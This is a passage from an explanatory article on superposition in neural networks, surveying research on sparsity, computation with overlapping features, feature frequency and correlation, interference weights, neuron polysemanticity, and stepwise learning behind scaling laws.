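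Each feature also takes up less space when features are sparser. In networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, Elhage and colleagues found that the number of dimensions per represented feature fell from one as sparsity rose, with a long plateau at one half, where the features formed opposite pairs. Individual features could also take up 2/3 of a dimension when arranged in a triangle, or 2/5 in a pentagon. The researchers suspected that this geometry was partly specific to their model.

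### How sparse is sparse enough?

Real networks have thousands of features, often with dozens active at once, so a theory based on inputs with one active feature is incomplete. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained the same toy model with 10,000 equally important features, an average of 50 active per input, and varied the number of dimensions.

In narrow networks, some features had directions of ordinary length and the rest had directions of almost zero length, even though all the features were statistically identical. As the networks got wider, the second group shrank until the networks represented every feature. Even the narrow networks used superposition, since they represented more features than they had dimensions.

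If on average k of n features are active, the width a network needs to represent all n grows in proportion to k log(n/k). For k = 50 and n = 10,000, k log(n/k) is about 265, and the required width is some constant multiple of that. The network needs this width because each active feature adds a little noise to the reading of every other feature. In m dimensions, the squared overlap of two random directions averages 1/m, so the noise from k active features has a variance proportional to k/m. When that noise is large, ignoring a feature produces less error than reading it badly.

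By this measure, a feature set is sparse if few features are active at once compared with the number of dimensions. Natural data could meet that condition. For the realistic synthetic features of SynthSAEBench, k log(n/k) is about 210, which is below the benchmark's 768 dimensions. However, the calculation assumes that features are independent and equally frequent, and natural features are neither.

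Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, found a different condition in a network whose neurons square their inputs and whose task is to output a weighted sum of squared features. They define a feature's capacity as the fraction of a dimension it takes up:

C_i = (W_i · W_i)² / Σ_j (W_i · W_j)²

The capacities of all features add up to at most the number of dimensions. In the best solution, features share dimensions only if their kurtosis is above 3. Otherwise, each feature gets a whole dimension or none. For a feature with mean zero, kurtosis is the average of x⁴ divided by the square of the average of x², and it is high when most of the variation comes from rare, large values. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3.

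A feature that is active with probability q and then takes a value drawn uniformly from −1 to 1 has a kurtosis of 9/(5q), which exceeds 3 when q is below 0.6. A Fourier wave over all the numbers of a modular addition task has a kurtosis of only 1.5. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to that task, since it assumes independent features and several waves of the same number aren't independent. Still, the waves' kurtosis is well below 3, the threshold below which sharing doesn't help.

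### Computing with overlapping features

So far the network has only stored features and read them back. Real networks also compute new features from old ones, and the theory of that computation depends even more on sparsity.

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies a network that receives m on-or-off features and has to compute the AND of every pair. The obvious method uses one neuron per pair, since ReLU(x_1 + x_2 − 1) is 1 if both features are on and 0 otherwise. With 100 features, that takes 4,950 neurons.

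Their construction shares neurons among pairs of features by connecting each neuron to a random subset of the features. Each neuron has a bias of −1, so it is active when at least two features in its subset are on. To read the AND of a particular pair, the construction averages all the neurons connected to both features. Other features sometimes activate some of those neurons, but averaging keeps the error small as long as few features are on.

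Suppose a neuron is connected to 10 of 100 features and is active when at least two of those 10 are on. If each input has three random features on, the neuron is active on about 2.6% of inputs, so its activity gives a lot of information about which features are on. If each input has 50 on, the neuron is active on more than 99% of inputs, so its activity hardly helps distinguish one pair of features from another.

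The proof assumes that at most s features are on at once, where s stays fixed as the number of features, m, grows. The abstract's figure of about m^(2/3) neurons for inputs that are themselves in superposition comes from the theorem for deep networks, where it is multiplied by s². The single-layer theorem requires fewer, about √m. All these figures leave out logarithmic factors. Shi and colleagues calculate that in the version without superposed inputs, the logarithmic factor is about 25 billion for a million features. The results therefore show how the number of neurons grows with m, but they don't give usable estimates of how many a real network needs.

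Adler and Shavit (2024) proved in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that a network with n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features for the kinds of task they studied, such as a chosen list of pairwise ANDs. They counted the possible tasks to find how much information the weights must hold. The weights have to specify which ANDs the network computes and in what order, which takes about M log M bits for M outputs. A layer connecting n neurons to n neurons has n² weights, so if each weight holds a few bits, M can't grow faster than n²/log n. By contrast, the number of features that n dimensions can store grows exponentially with n.

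Shi and colleagues explain that this limit and the result of Hänni and colleagues concern different tasks. The result seems to break the limit because, if about √m neurons are enough to compute the AND of every pair of m features, then n neurons can compute on the order of n⁴ ANDs. But Hänni and colleagues' network always computes the same complete set of pairs, so its weights don't have to encode which pairs to compute. A fair comparison would also have to count the parts of the network that encode the inputs and read out the answers.

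Adler and Shavit proved their limit using inputs with just two active features, so it also applies to networks that must handle denser inputs. But their construction, which comes close to the limit, depends on sparsity because it assumes that the number of active features stays below a constant. Allowing up to v active features multiplies the number of neurons by a factor that grows as v2^v log m. They also report that a single layer that computed pairwise ANDs with even modest superposition, for any number of active inputs, would refute the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture. This conjecture from complexity theory concerns how quickly a computer can find two vectors at right angles in a large collection.

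### What trained networks learn to compute

Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, tested whether training finds circuits like these. The network had 100 inputs, exactly three of them on at a time, and 1,000 neurons to compute all 4,950 pairwise ANDs. Each input and output had its own dimension, so only the neurons were scarce.

The trained network found a circuit that worked, but not the one in the proofs. In the construction by Hänni and colleagues, each neuron reads a small subset of the inputs. In the trained network, every neuron read every input, with a weight close to one of two values (0.1 and −0.25 are typical). For any pair of inputs, the neurons fall into four classes according to which weight they give each member. With a bias of 0.05 and no interference from other inputs, their activity is:

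| Inputs on | Both weights 0.1 (A) | 0.1 and −0.25 (B1) | −0.25 and 0.1 (B2) | Both weights −0.25 (C) | 4(A + C − B1 − B2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| First only | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last column is the AND of the two inputs. The third active input adds noise, and averaging over many neurons reduces it. Newgas estimates that with s active inputs and d neurons, the variance of the error scales as s²/d. At low s, this is better than the construction by Hänni and colleagues, although the estimate relies on several unproved approximations. Weight decay also favors spreading a computation over many neurons.

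Newgas calls this circuit dense because of its connections, but its inputs were still sparse. The circuit began to break down when about ten of the 100 inputs were active, particularly in networks with no more neurons than inputs. Some of those networks output roughly 0.4 times the sum of the two inputs, which is not an AND. In others, the first layer stayed near its random starting values and the network relied entirely on the output weights.

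Even very sparse inputs don't guarantee that training will produce a computation in which features share neurons. In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features. Each feature was active on 2% of inputs, so an input had two active features on average. With the usual squared error, the network computed the ReLU perfectly for half the features and ignored the other half.

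Training on the fourth power of the error instead led the network to compute all 100 features about equally well. Each feature used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served ten to twelve features. Ignoring half the features gave a fourth-power error about 28 times as large as this solution's. Raising errors to a higher power penalizes large errors more heavily, so missing a feature completely adds far more to the total than many small errors do. Every exponent tested above 2 gave a similar result.

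An earlier version of this experiment seemed to show sharing with ordinary squared error. According to Shi and colleagues, Bhagat and colleagues traced that result to an extra connection around the neurons, which changed the task by mixing the features together. In the storage model of Elhage and colleagues, however, squared error is enough to produce sharing. So the sparsity needed for sharing depends on both the task and the loss.

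### What a dense task can show about superposition

Newgas's task has 161,700 equally likely inputs, one for each choice of three features from 100. It is exhaustive in the same sense as modular addition, yet the network learned to share its neurons. So neither uniform sampling nor a complete list of inputs prevents sharing.

Modular addition lacks two of the conditions for superposition, since its features are dense and the network has room for all of them. Either could explain why the directions in a trained network overlap so little, so we can't tell from the directions which one is responsible. A narrower network would help separate the two explanations. If it had too few dimensions for all the waves that a wider network uses, the toy model suggests that it would drop some frequencies instead of packing them into overlapping directions. Dropping a few would probably do little harm, because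 modular addition works with many different sets of frequencies.

Such an experiment would test the prediction that dense features don't share dimensions. It couldn't show how well a network filters interference between sparse features, or how many of them it can represent at a given width. Testing those would require a task with more sparse features than the network has dimensions.

Modular addition can also involve sparse features if the network memorizes the answers, because only one entry of a lookup table is active at a time. This is the easiest case for superposition. A network might therefore use superposition early in training, while it memorizes, and stop using it after learning the Fourier solution, even though the data stays the same.

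It is still uncertain how much of a network's computation on natural data the sparse theory covers. Hänni and colleagues say it is an open question whether even a significant fraction of features in real networks are sparse. Language models do have some dense features, and modular addition may be a better guide to these than toy models with sparse inputs.

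## What changes when features are unequally frequent and correlated?

The data in most toy models of superposition are sparse, but otherwise as uniform as the inputs to modular addition. Every feature is equally likely to be active, and knowing that one is active gives no information about the others. Words in English text are unequally frequent and correlated. "City" is far more common than "Beatles", and a page that contains "Beatles" probably contains "Lennon" too.

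A feature's frequency affects whether it is worth representing, because errors on a rare feature seldom occur. Correlations between features affect how much harm overlap does, because if two features usually occur together, a signal that leaks from one into the reading of the other may well be correct.

### Dropping rare features or squeezing them in

Liu and colleagues studied unequal frequencies with their adapted toy model, in which the feature of rank i is active with probability p_i, proportional to 1/i^α. An active feature takes a random value between 0 and 2, and on average one feature is active per input. Most of their networks had 1,000 features and between 10 and 100 dimensions. Every training step used fresh inputs.

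Liu and colleagues controlled the amount of superposition by changing the training method, not the data. Ordinary weight decay shrinks a feature direction to almost zero length if it does little to reduce the loss. They also used a reversed version that pulls each direction toward length 1. After training, most directions had a length near 0 or near 1, and they counted a feature as represented if its length was above 1/2. A network represented roughly as many features as it had dimensions under strong weight decay, and nearly all the features under the reversed version. They call these two cases weak and strong superposition.

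Under weak superposition the loss is easy to work out. Suppose the network represents the K most common features perfectly and ignores the rest. An ignored feature causes an error equal to its own value whenever it is active, and the average square of a value between 0 and 2 is 4/3. The loss is therefore

L = (4/3) Σ_{i>K} p_i

or 4/3 times the summed frequency of the dropped features. If α is above 1 and there are far more features than dimensions, the sum is close to the integral of 1/i^α from K upward, which is proportional to 1/K^(α−1). With K close to the number of dimensions m, the loss falls as 1/m^(α−1). The losses of the trained networks closely matched the formula.

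Applied to 50,000 features, the formula gives the following shares of feature activations that a network misses if it keeps one feature per dimension:

| Dimensions | α = 0 (equal frequencies) | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 98% | 34% | 2.1% |
| 2,000 | 96% | 28% | 1.4% |
| 4,000 | 92% | 22% | 0.9% |

When all features are equally frequent, a network that ignores 98% of them misses 98% of the activations. When α is 1.5, it can miss only about 2%. A steep skew therefore weakens the case for superposition, even though the rare features are extremely sparse. Word frequencies, with α near 1, are in between. A network that ignores rare words misses many activations, and adding dimensions reduces that number only slowly.

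Under strong superposition the network represents every feature, so the loss comes from overlap. If feature j is active with value v, the reading of feature i picks up v(W_i · W_j), and the squared error is v²(W_i · W_j)². Geometry limits how small these errors can be. Among ν directions of length 1 in m dimensions, the largest squared overlap is at least

(ν − m) / (m(ν − 1))

For 50,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions, this is 0.00098, or about 1/m. When the directions are spread out this evenly, an active feature disturbs each of the others by an amount that scales with 1/m, whether the active feature is common or rare. The average over all features therefore scales with 1/m too, so doubling the width halves the loss. The ReLU and the biases lower the loss, but in the analysis by Liu and colleagues they don't change this rate.

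They tested the prediction on 10,240 features with three frequency patterns: a power law with α = 1.2, an exponential decline and a linear decline. Under strong superposition, the loss fell roughly as 1/m for all three. Under weak superposition, the loss was higher and followed a power law only when the frequencies did.

The 1/m rule fails when feature frequencies fall very steeply. At most m(m+1)/2 directions can have equally small overlaps with one another. In the trained networks, about m²/2 of the more common features had overlaps near the minimum, and the rarer ones overlapped more. The summed frequency of those rarer features scales as 1/m^(2(α−1)). The measured exponent was roughly the larger of 1 and 2(α − 1), so it stayed near 1 until α reached about 1.5 and then rose. This is odd because the error that shrinks more slowly, which has the smaller exponent, normally ends up dominating.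 Liu and colleagues suggest that with very skewed data, training concentrates on reducing the errors of the most common features, which leaves mostly the errors of the rare ones. They observed this pattern in their networks but have not derived it.

The loss rose in proportion to the number of features active at once, but the exponent didn't change. This test covered only sparse data, because with 1,000 features and α = 1, the average number of active features can't exceed about 7.5.

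### Do language models follow the 1/m rule?

Liu and colleagues then looked at four families of openly available language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia), with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature. A language model's output matrix has one direction per token, which the model uses to score how likely that token is to come next. The mean squared overlap between these directions fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the model's width. Token frequencies followed a power law with exponent α close to 1, for which strong superposition predicts a loss that also falls as 1/m.

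They fitted the models' losses with a power of 1/m plus a constant for the part of text that no model can predict, and found an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04. They calculated an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06 from the published Chinchilla scaling results. If these models simply dropped their rarest tokens, the exponent would be near 0 because α is near 1, so the measurements are strong evidence against that explanation.

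These results are weaker evidence that interference explains the whole improvement. The overlap measurement shows that token directions are spread through the available space, but this could happen without any careful arrangement, since randomly chosen directions also have a mean squared overlap of 1/m. The wider models in these families are also deeper. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that depth contributes to the loss and suggest that its contribution shrinks at a similar rate, but they can't calculate that contribution.

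They also don't know why language models end up in strong superposition without the reversed weight decay. One possible reason is that the models have enough dimensions for all their tokens to be among the m²/2 features with small overlaps. About 320 dimensions would be enough for 50,000 tokens, and even the smallest GPT-2 has 768.

### When overlap helps

The features in these toy networks were still independent. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) studied the effects of natural correlations in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* by replacing the synthetic features with words from Wikipedia articles. They took the 10,000 most common words, leaving out words such as "the" and "of". Each input had a 1 for every word that appeared in a block of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs and a 0 for every word that didn't. They used about 1.6 million inputs for training and 180,000 for validation.

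The network was the ReLU network from the toy model of superposition. As with synthetic data, the researchers knew every feature in advance, but these features had natural frequencies and correlations. Before the ReLU, the reading of feature i is

‖W_i‖² x_i + Σ_{j≠i} (W_i · W_j) x_j + b_i

where the sum is the interference. Suppose that two words always appear together. The network can give both the same direction, with length 1/√2, so that ‖W_i‖² and the overlap are both 1/2. When the words appear, each reading gets 1/2 from its own word and 1/2 from the other, which adds up to the correct value of 1. One dimension stores both words perfectly, and interference supplies half of each answer. For two independent dense features, this same arrangement is the averaging solution, and it can't tell them apart.

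More generally, a network without a ReLU can reconstruct its features exactly if all their variation fits into m dimensions. The interference on each feature is then proportional to that feature's deviation from its average. Text meets this condition only approximately, and the variation that doesn't fit produces ordinary noise, which a ReLU and a negative bias can filter out. Prieto and colleagues use the term "linear superposition" for features that overlap but that a network can still recover without a ReLU.

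Linear superposition also needs smaller weights. Filtering out interference requires directions of length about 1, so the squared lengths add up to roughly the number of features, while with linear superposition they add up to only m, the number of dimensions. For 10,000 words in 800 dimensions, that is an average squared length of 0.08 per word. Weight decay therefore favors linear superposition when features are correlated. In the networks of Liu and colleagues, whose features were independent, it made the network drop features. The two experiments also can't use the same test for whether a feature is represented, because a squared length of 0.08 means a length of 0.28, which would count as dropped under the cutoff of 1/2.

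Prieto and colleagues first tried 12 synthetic features correlated in a cycle. With fewer than six dimensions, the ReLU network arranged the features in a circle. With six to ten, it placed them in the opposite pairs seen with independent features, and with 12 it gave each feature its own dimension. So correlations shape the geometry most when there are few dimensions relative to the number of features.

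The Wikipedia networks showed a similar pattern. With 200 dimensions, words formed clusters by meaning, such as verbs, names and sports terms. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions, but weight decay strengthened them again. The months formed a circle in calendar order, because January appears more often with December and February than with August. A readout without a ReLU recovered the months with an R² of 0.98. "December" also raised the reading for "Christmas". When all twelve months were present, their effects on "Christmas" nearly canceled, so a list of months didn't produce a false reading for "Christmas".

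How a network stored a word depended partly on the word's frequency. With 800 dimensions and an R² threshold of 0.5, the 522 most frequent words were in linear superposition, while 4,073 others needed the ReLU. "Beatles" was too rare to get a dimension nearly to itself. The network could hardly reconstruct it when it was the only word in the input, but its R² was above 0.5 on real passages. The surrounding words improved its reconstruction in 81% of the validation passages containing "Beatles". A network like this probably handles a rare word well only when the word appears with those that usually accompany it.

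The experiment covers only how a network stores words when it uses the same weights for storing and reading. Prieto and colleagues also don't yet have a full theory of when a network will use correlations and when it will filter out interference.

### The same circle with a different cause

Networks trained on modular addition also arrange numbers in circles, but correlations can't be the reason, because every pair is equally common and knowing the first number doesn't help predict the second. Prieto and colleagues distinguish features that record whether something is present, such as a word, from features that record a quantity, such as a coordinate or a cosine. In their explanation, the months form a circle because of which months appear together, while the numbers form one because the network needs their sines and cosines to do the addition.

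They tested this on a modular addition network by deleting parts of its representation of the numbers. Keeping only the sine and cosine directions removed more than 90% of the dimensions, but accuracy was still 94%. When they deleted only those directions, accuracy fell to 3%. They also trained a network to give the compass direction from one large American city to another. It learned the cities' coordinates, again from pairs with no correlations. Accuracy was 93% when they kept only the coordinates and 22% when they deleted them.

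Overlapping directions are therefore not enough to show that a network uses superposition. In the network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed, 113 numbers share ten dimensions. They look very crowded if counted as 113 separate features, but the overlap between two numbers reflects how far apart they are on each circle, which is information the network needs. In a language model, the directions of tokens with related meanings may also overlap because the tokens share features.

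### Connections that exist only because features overlap

Overlap between features also makes a network's weights harder to study. To trace a circuit, researchers often multiply together the weights on the path between two layers, which shows how strongly each earlier feature affects each later one. Some of these connections are useful, but others, called interference weights, exist only because the features overlap. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) at Anthropic studied interference weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* and describe their results as very preliminary.

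Three features in a plane, 120 degrees apart, are again the simplest example. Suppose the network's task is to copy each feature to its own output. The only useful connections are from each feature to itself, with strength 1, but the matrix WᵀW also contains a connection of −1/2 between every two different features. The task has no rule that the features exclude one another, but a researcher reading this matrix might conclude that the network had learned one, because each feature appears to suppress the other two. When only one feature is active, the ReLU removes the effect of these negative connections.

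Olah and colleagues trained a network with 100 features in 20 dimensions, each feature active on 2% of inputs. They measured how much the loss changed when they deleted each connection, to tell the useful connections from the interference weights. They also trained a second network from a different random start. The useful connections were strongly positive in both networks, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other.

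In that network, the size of a connection was by itself a fair guide to whether it was useful. In a harder version, 128 features shared 16 dimensions and the network had to combine features as well as copy them. Size was a poor guide there because some useful connections were no stronger than interference weights. Earlier work at Anthropic had found the same in a small language model, for a feature that responds to base64 (a way of writing data as text). A researcher who ignores all weak connections would therefore miss part of the real circuit.

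Testing connections one at a time is impractical in a large model, since two layers with ten million features each have 100 trillion possible connections between them. Estimates that take less computation, such as a connection's average effect on real inputs, look promising in the toy networks. Researchers can also trace only the connections that matter for one particular input, which Anthropic does partly to avoid interference weights. This explains a single answer but doesn't describe the whole model.

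Interference weights are probably largest on connections that start at rare features. A spurious connection does harm only when the feature at its start is active, so removing it lowers the training loss less if that feature is rare. In Liu and colleagues' networks, rarer features had larger overlaps. If the same is true of language models, the most misleading connections will often involve features for which researchers have few examples to check.

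Correlations also matter. Olah and colleagues trained a network on two sets of 100 features, where features from different sets never appeared together. The connections between the sets varied more than those within each set, and some were very strongly negative. These connections can be large because they never disturb a feature that is present.

A dense task with spare width wouldn't show any of this. There is little reason for the features in modular addition to overlap, so there need not be any spurious connections between them. Even if some survived training, there are only 100 possible connections between ten directions, few enough to test one by one. The network's unwanted waves, such as those in a − b, come from multiplying features together and would appear even without overlap. So although Nanda and colleagues read an algorithm from the weights, their success isn't evidence that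 the same method would work on a network with thousands of overlapping features.

### How mixed are real neurons?

Many researchers came to believe in superposition partly because of polysemantic neurons, which respond to several apparently unrelated things. They reasoned that a network with more features than neurons has to pack unrelated features into the same neuron. In late 2026, several studies argued that such neurons are much less common than researchers had thought.

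In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire reported a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a large language model. The audit treated each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 90% of these halves had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

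The two figures come from different models, tools and standards. For a closer comparison, reported in Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL, the model in the 2023 project. About 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons now appeared to have one main meaning, so better tools and a different standard account for much of the change. Cammarata also says that the percentage depends on what counts as one thing and on how many of a neuron's weak activations the audit includes. For example, one neuron in the Qwen audit activated strongly for the Titanic, but its weak activations included other voyages and steam engines.

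Cammarata's explanation is that neurons gradually add related features to the ones they already detect. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The best-known polysemantic neuron, in the image model InceptionV1, responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects pointed, V-shaped outlines. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames.

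Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the model with later improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. If the original neurons had been hard to interpret because the network was too small, changing the architecture shouldn't have fixed the problem. Across versions that differed 300-fold in size, smaller networks had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, while larger networks had separate neurons for specific kinds.

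In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic in November 2026, Shone and Dunlap studied what neurons contribute to a model's output. A neuron always adds the same direction to the model's activations, multiplied by how active the neuron is, so a neuron that mixed two unrelated outputs would add both whenever it was active. Shone and Dunlap interpreted these directions and tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

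Neurons can still respond to unrelated inputs. One neuron in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of those neurons represent concepts related to the fact.

Other work on neurons suggests the same. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) found that neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026), a technical companion to Cammarata's essay, found that removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each text raised the loss of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role or one dominant role, although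 Tigges and colleagues accept that some are genuinely polysemantic.

Neel Nanda, who led the modular addition study and now leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, thinks that Cammarata's essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. He also doubts that understanding part of what a neuron does can guarantee understanding all of it. The first objection applies less to Shone and Dunlap's result, because a neuron's output is more specific than the range of inputs that activate it, but they still had to judge which concepts are unrelated.

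### Is superposition compatible with clean neurons?

*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes superposition from polysemantic neurons. Suppose a network stores two features in two neurons, using the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both neurons respond to both features, so both are polysemantic. But there is no superposition, because the directions are at right angles and there are as many dimensions as features.

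The reverse can also happen. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, which all add their outputs to the same 1,600-dimensional activations. With 192 neurons per dimension, their output directions can't all be at right angles, even if each neuron has exactly one meaning. Unless the great majority of neurons are near-duplicates, a model of this shape can only have neurons with one meaning each if the activations they share are in superposition. The token directions that Liu and colleagues measured are also in that shared space, so the neuron studies don't contradict their findings.

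In the Wikipedia experiment, where the features had natural correlations, the network put related words together when space was tight. This resembles Cammarata's broad car neurons, but only suggestively, because the Wikipedia network applies no ReLU to its compressed layer and individual neurons there have no special role. The studies still conflict with the idea that a network short of neurons packs unrelated features together more or less arbitrarily. That idea comes naturally from toy models with independent features, where no two features are more closely related than any others.

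The neuron results are also evidence against widespread use of circuits like the one Newgas found, where every neuron helps to compute thousands of outputs. Such circuits could still exist among the weak activations that Tigges and colleagues removed. Removing them raised loss by only 2.9%, so they can't matter much on average. But common words dominate that average, and loss on rare words and facts could have risen much more.

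## How are rare features learned, and do interpretability tools find them?

Training favors common features because a network learns by reducing its average loss. Sparse autoencoders have the same bias, since they learn by reducing an average reconstruction error. A rare feature may therefore be missing from an autoencoder's features either because the network never learned it or because the network learned it and the autoencoder did not.

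### Five hundred small problems

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) built multitask sparse parity, a task made up of subtasks with known frequencies. The network receives 100 random bits and has to give the parity of three of them, meaning whether an odd number of the three are 1s. Each of the 500 subtasks has its own three positions, and 500 extra control bits indicate which subtask the network faces.

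The 100 task bits are uniformly random, so only the subtask frequencies are skewed. Subtask k appears with probability proportional to 1/k^α, with α = 1.4 in the main experiment. (Michaud and colleagues write this exponent as α + 1, so their α is 0.4.) At that setting, the most common subtask makes up about 35% of the examples and the rarest about 0.006%. Their batches of 20,000 examples each contain roughly 6,900 of the most common subtask and one of the rarest.

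When networks with a single layer of ReLU neurons were trained, the loss on each subtask stayed on a plateau and then dropped quickly. The drops came roughly in order of frequency, starting with the most common subtasks. Because the drops came at different times, the loss averaged over all 500 subtasks declined smoothly.

The pattern was the same across training sets of 10,000 to 5 million examples. The network learned each subtask only when the amount of data exceeded a rough threshold for that subtask. The rarest subtask appears 0.6 times on average in the smallest training set and about 290 times in the largest. Networks with more neurons also solved more subtasks, although this trend was noisier, possibly because the random initial weights influence which subtasks a small network learns.

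### From frequencies to a scaling law

Language models follow scaling laws: their loss falls roughly as a power of the number of parameters or training examples. Michaud and colleagues derive such a law from the frequencies of subtasks alone. Suppose a network has learned only the n most common subtasks, and each example of an unlearned subtask adds the same amount to the loss. The excess loss is then proportional to the summed frequency of the missing subtasks, as it is for a network that drops its rarest features for lack of room. If there are many subtasks and α is above 1, the excess loss falls as 1/n^(α−1). Here, though, the network may just not have learned the rare subtasks yet, and more data can fix that.

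To find how n depends on the data, suppose that a network needs τ examples of a subtask to learn it. A training set of D examples contains about Dp_k examples of subtask k, where p_k is its frequency, so the rarest subtask the network learns is the one for which Dp_n = τ. Since p_n is proportional to 1/n^α, n grows as D^(1/α), and the excess loss falls as

1/D^((α−1)/α)

If network size is the limit and each subtask uses the same number of parameters, then n is proportional to the number of parameters N, and the excess loss falls as 1/N^(α−1). At α = 1.4, halving the excess loss takes about 5.7 times as many parameters or 11 times as much data. The trained networks roughly matched these predictions.

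If all 500 subtasks were equally common, each would reach τ examples at about the same point, when the training set held 500τ examples. The loss would then fall in one drop instead of following a power law. Modular addition has no rare part, so it can't show how long a model takes to learn a rare rule or how the delays for many such rules add up to a smooth loss curve.

### Do language models learn in steps?

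Michaud and colleagues propose that language consists of many separate skills and facts, which they call quanta, whose frequencies follow a power law. They measured the loss of seven Pythia models on about 10 million tokens. Over the first six sizes, the average loss fell with model size N as 1/N^0.083, which in their theory implies a frequency exponent of α = 1.083. The seventh and largest model didn't fit the curve.

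Michaud and colleagues also looked for the quanta directly in the smallest model. They took 10,000 tokens that it predicted confidently and correctly, and grouped those that would change its weights in similar directions during training. Many groups made sense, such as one for continuing a numerical sequence. Group sizes fell with rank at an exponent of about 1.24. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so this is consistent with 1.083 but also with many other values.

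The loss on most individual tokens fell at several model sizes instead of just one. This may be because several quanta contribute to predicting one token, but the paper concedes that gradual learning might be a simpler explanation. Frequencies also aren't the only possible source of the scaling law, since Liu and colleagues can explain much of the gain from wider models by reduced overlap.

Newer evidence that learning happens in steps comes from much larger experiments. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) followed individual tokens in context through more than 110 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters and up to 300 billion training tokens. They fitted an S-shaped curve to each token's loss and defined the token's learning time as the midpoint of its main drop. When they aligned the curves at these midpoints, the average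 drops had very similar shapes whether tokens were learned early or late. The number of tokens learned at each stage was enough to reconstruct how fast the average loss fell.

This supports the idea that a smooth average hides separate events. It is weaker evidence about how sudden each event is, because an S-shaped curve with an adjustable width can also fit a fairly gradual decline.

Rarer tokens were learned later on average, as the frequency account predicts. But tokens that require a long stretch of earlier text were also learned later, and code was learned later than books and general web pages. A token's learning time therefore reflects its difficulty as well as its frequency, and the two are hard to separate in natural text.

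### Storing an answer or finding it in the context

A network doesn't need to store a rare fact that appears earlier in the same text, because it can copy the fact from there. Chan and colleagues used labeled images of handwritten characters to test how the frequencies in the training data affect whether a network stores or copies information.

Each training sequence showed the network eight labeled images of characters and then a ninth to label. In 90% of the sequences, the ninth character's class also appeared three times among the first eight, so the network could find the label there. In the other 10%, the label wasn't reliably there. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could also label the ninth image by memorizing the labels.

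After training, one test used new characters with newly assigned labels, which only the context could reveal. A second test used characters from training but left them out of the context, so the network had to recall their labels from its weights. With 12,800 equally common classes, the network learned to use the context but stored no labels. When class frequencies followed a power law with an exponent of 1, it did well on the first test and stored the labels of the ten most common classes. With larger exponents, it began to lose the ability to use the context. At every exponent, accuracy on the remaining 12,790 classes was no better than chance.

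With equal frequencies, every class here was rare, at 0.008% of the draws, whereas each number in the modular addition task appears in 1.8% of the pairs. At an exponent of 1, the most common class accounts for about 10% of the draws and the tenth for about 1%, so the network has far more chances to store them. Skew may therefore help mainly by making a few classes common.

The number of classes also affects how quickly a network stores labels. In a separate comparison where all classes were equally frequent, a network trained on 1,600 classes stored labels much more slowly than networks trained on fewer classes, even with the same number of examples per class.

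The result for the rare classes is an average over 12,790 of them, so it could hide a few that the network stored. If the network had stored the next 50 classes, average accuracy would have risen by only 0.4 percentage points. The experiment shows that the network stored almost none of the rare classes, but not how frequent a class had to be for the network to store it.

Chan and colleagues warn that the best exponent may depend on the training setup. The architecture also matters. Recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time, never learned to use the context. Modular addition can't be used to test whether a network learns to use context, because its inputs contain two numbers and no worked examples to copy from.

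### Does the skew set the pace of learning?

In the parity task, the skills are unrelated to one another. Language also has a hierarchy, in which letters form words, words form phrases and phrases form sentences. Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025), in *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, studied how this hierarchy interacts with unequal frequencies.

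They generated sequences from an artificial grammar. A symbol at the top expands into several lower symbols by one of m rules, each lower symbol expands in turn, and the symbols at the bottom are the data. At one level of the hierarchy, the kth most common rule had a frequency proportional to 1/k^α. At the other levels, all rules were equally common.

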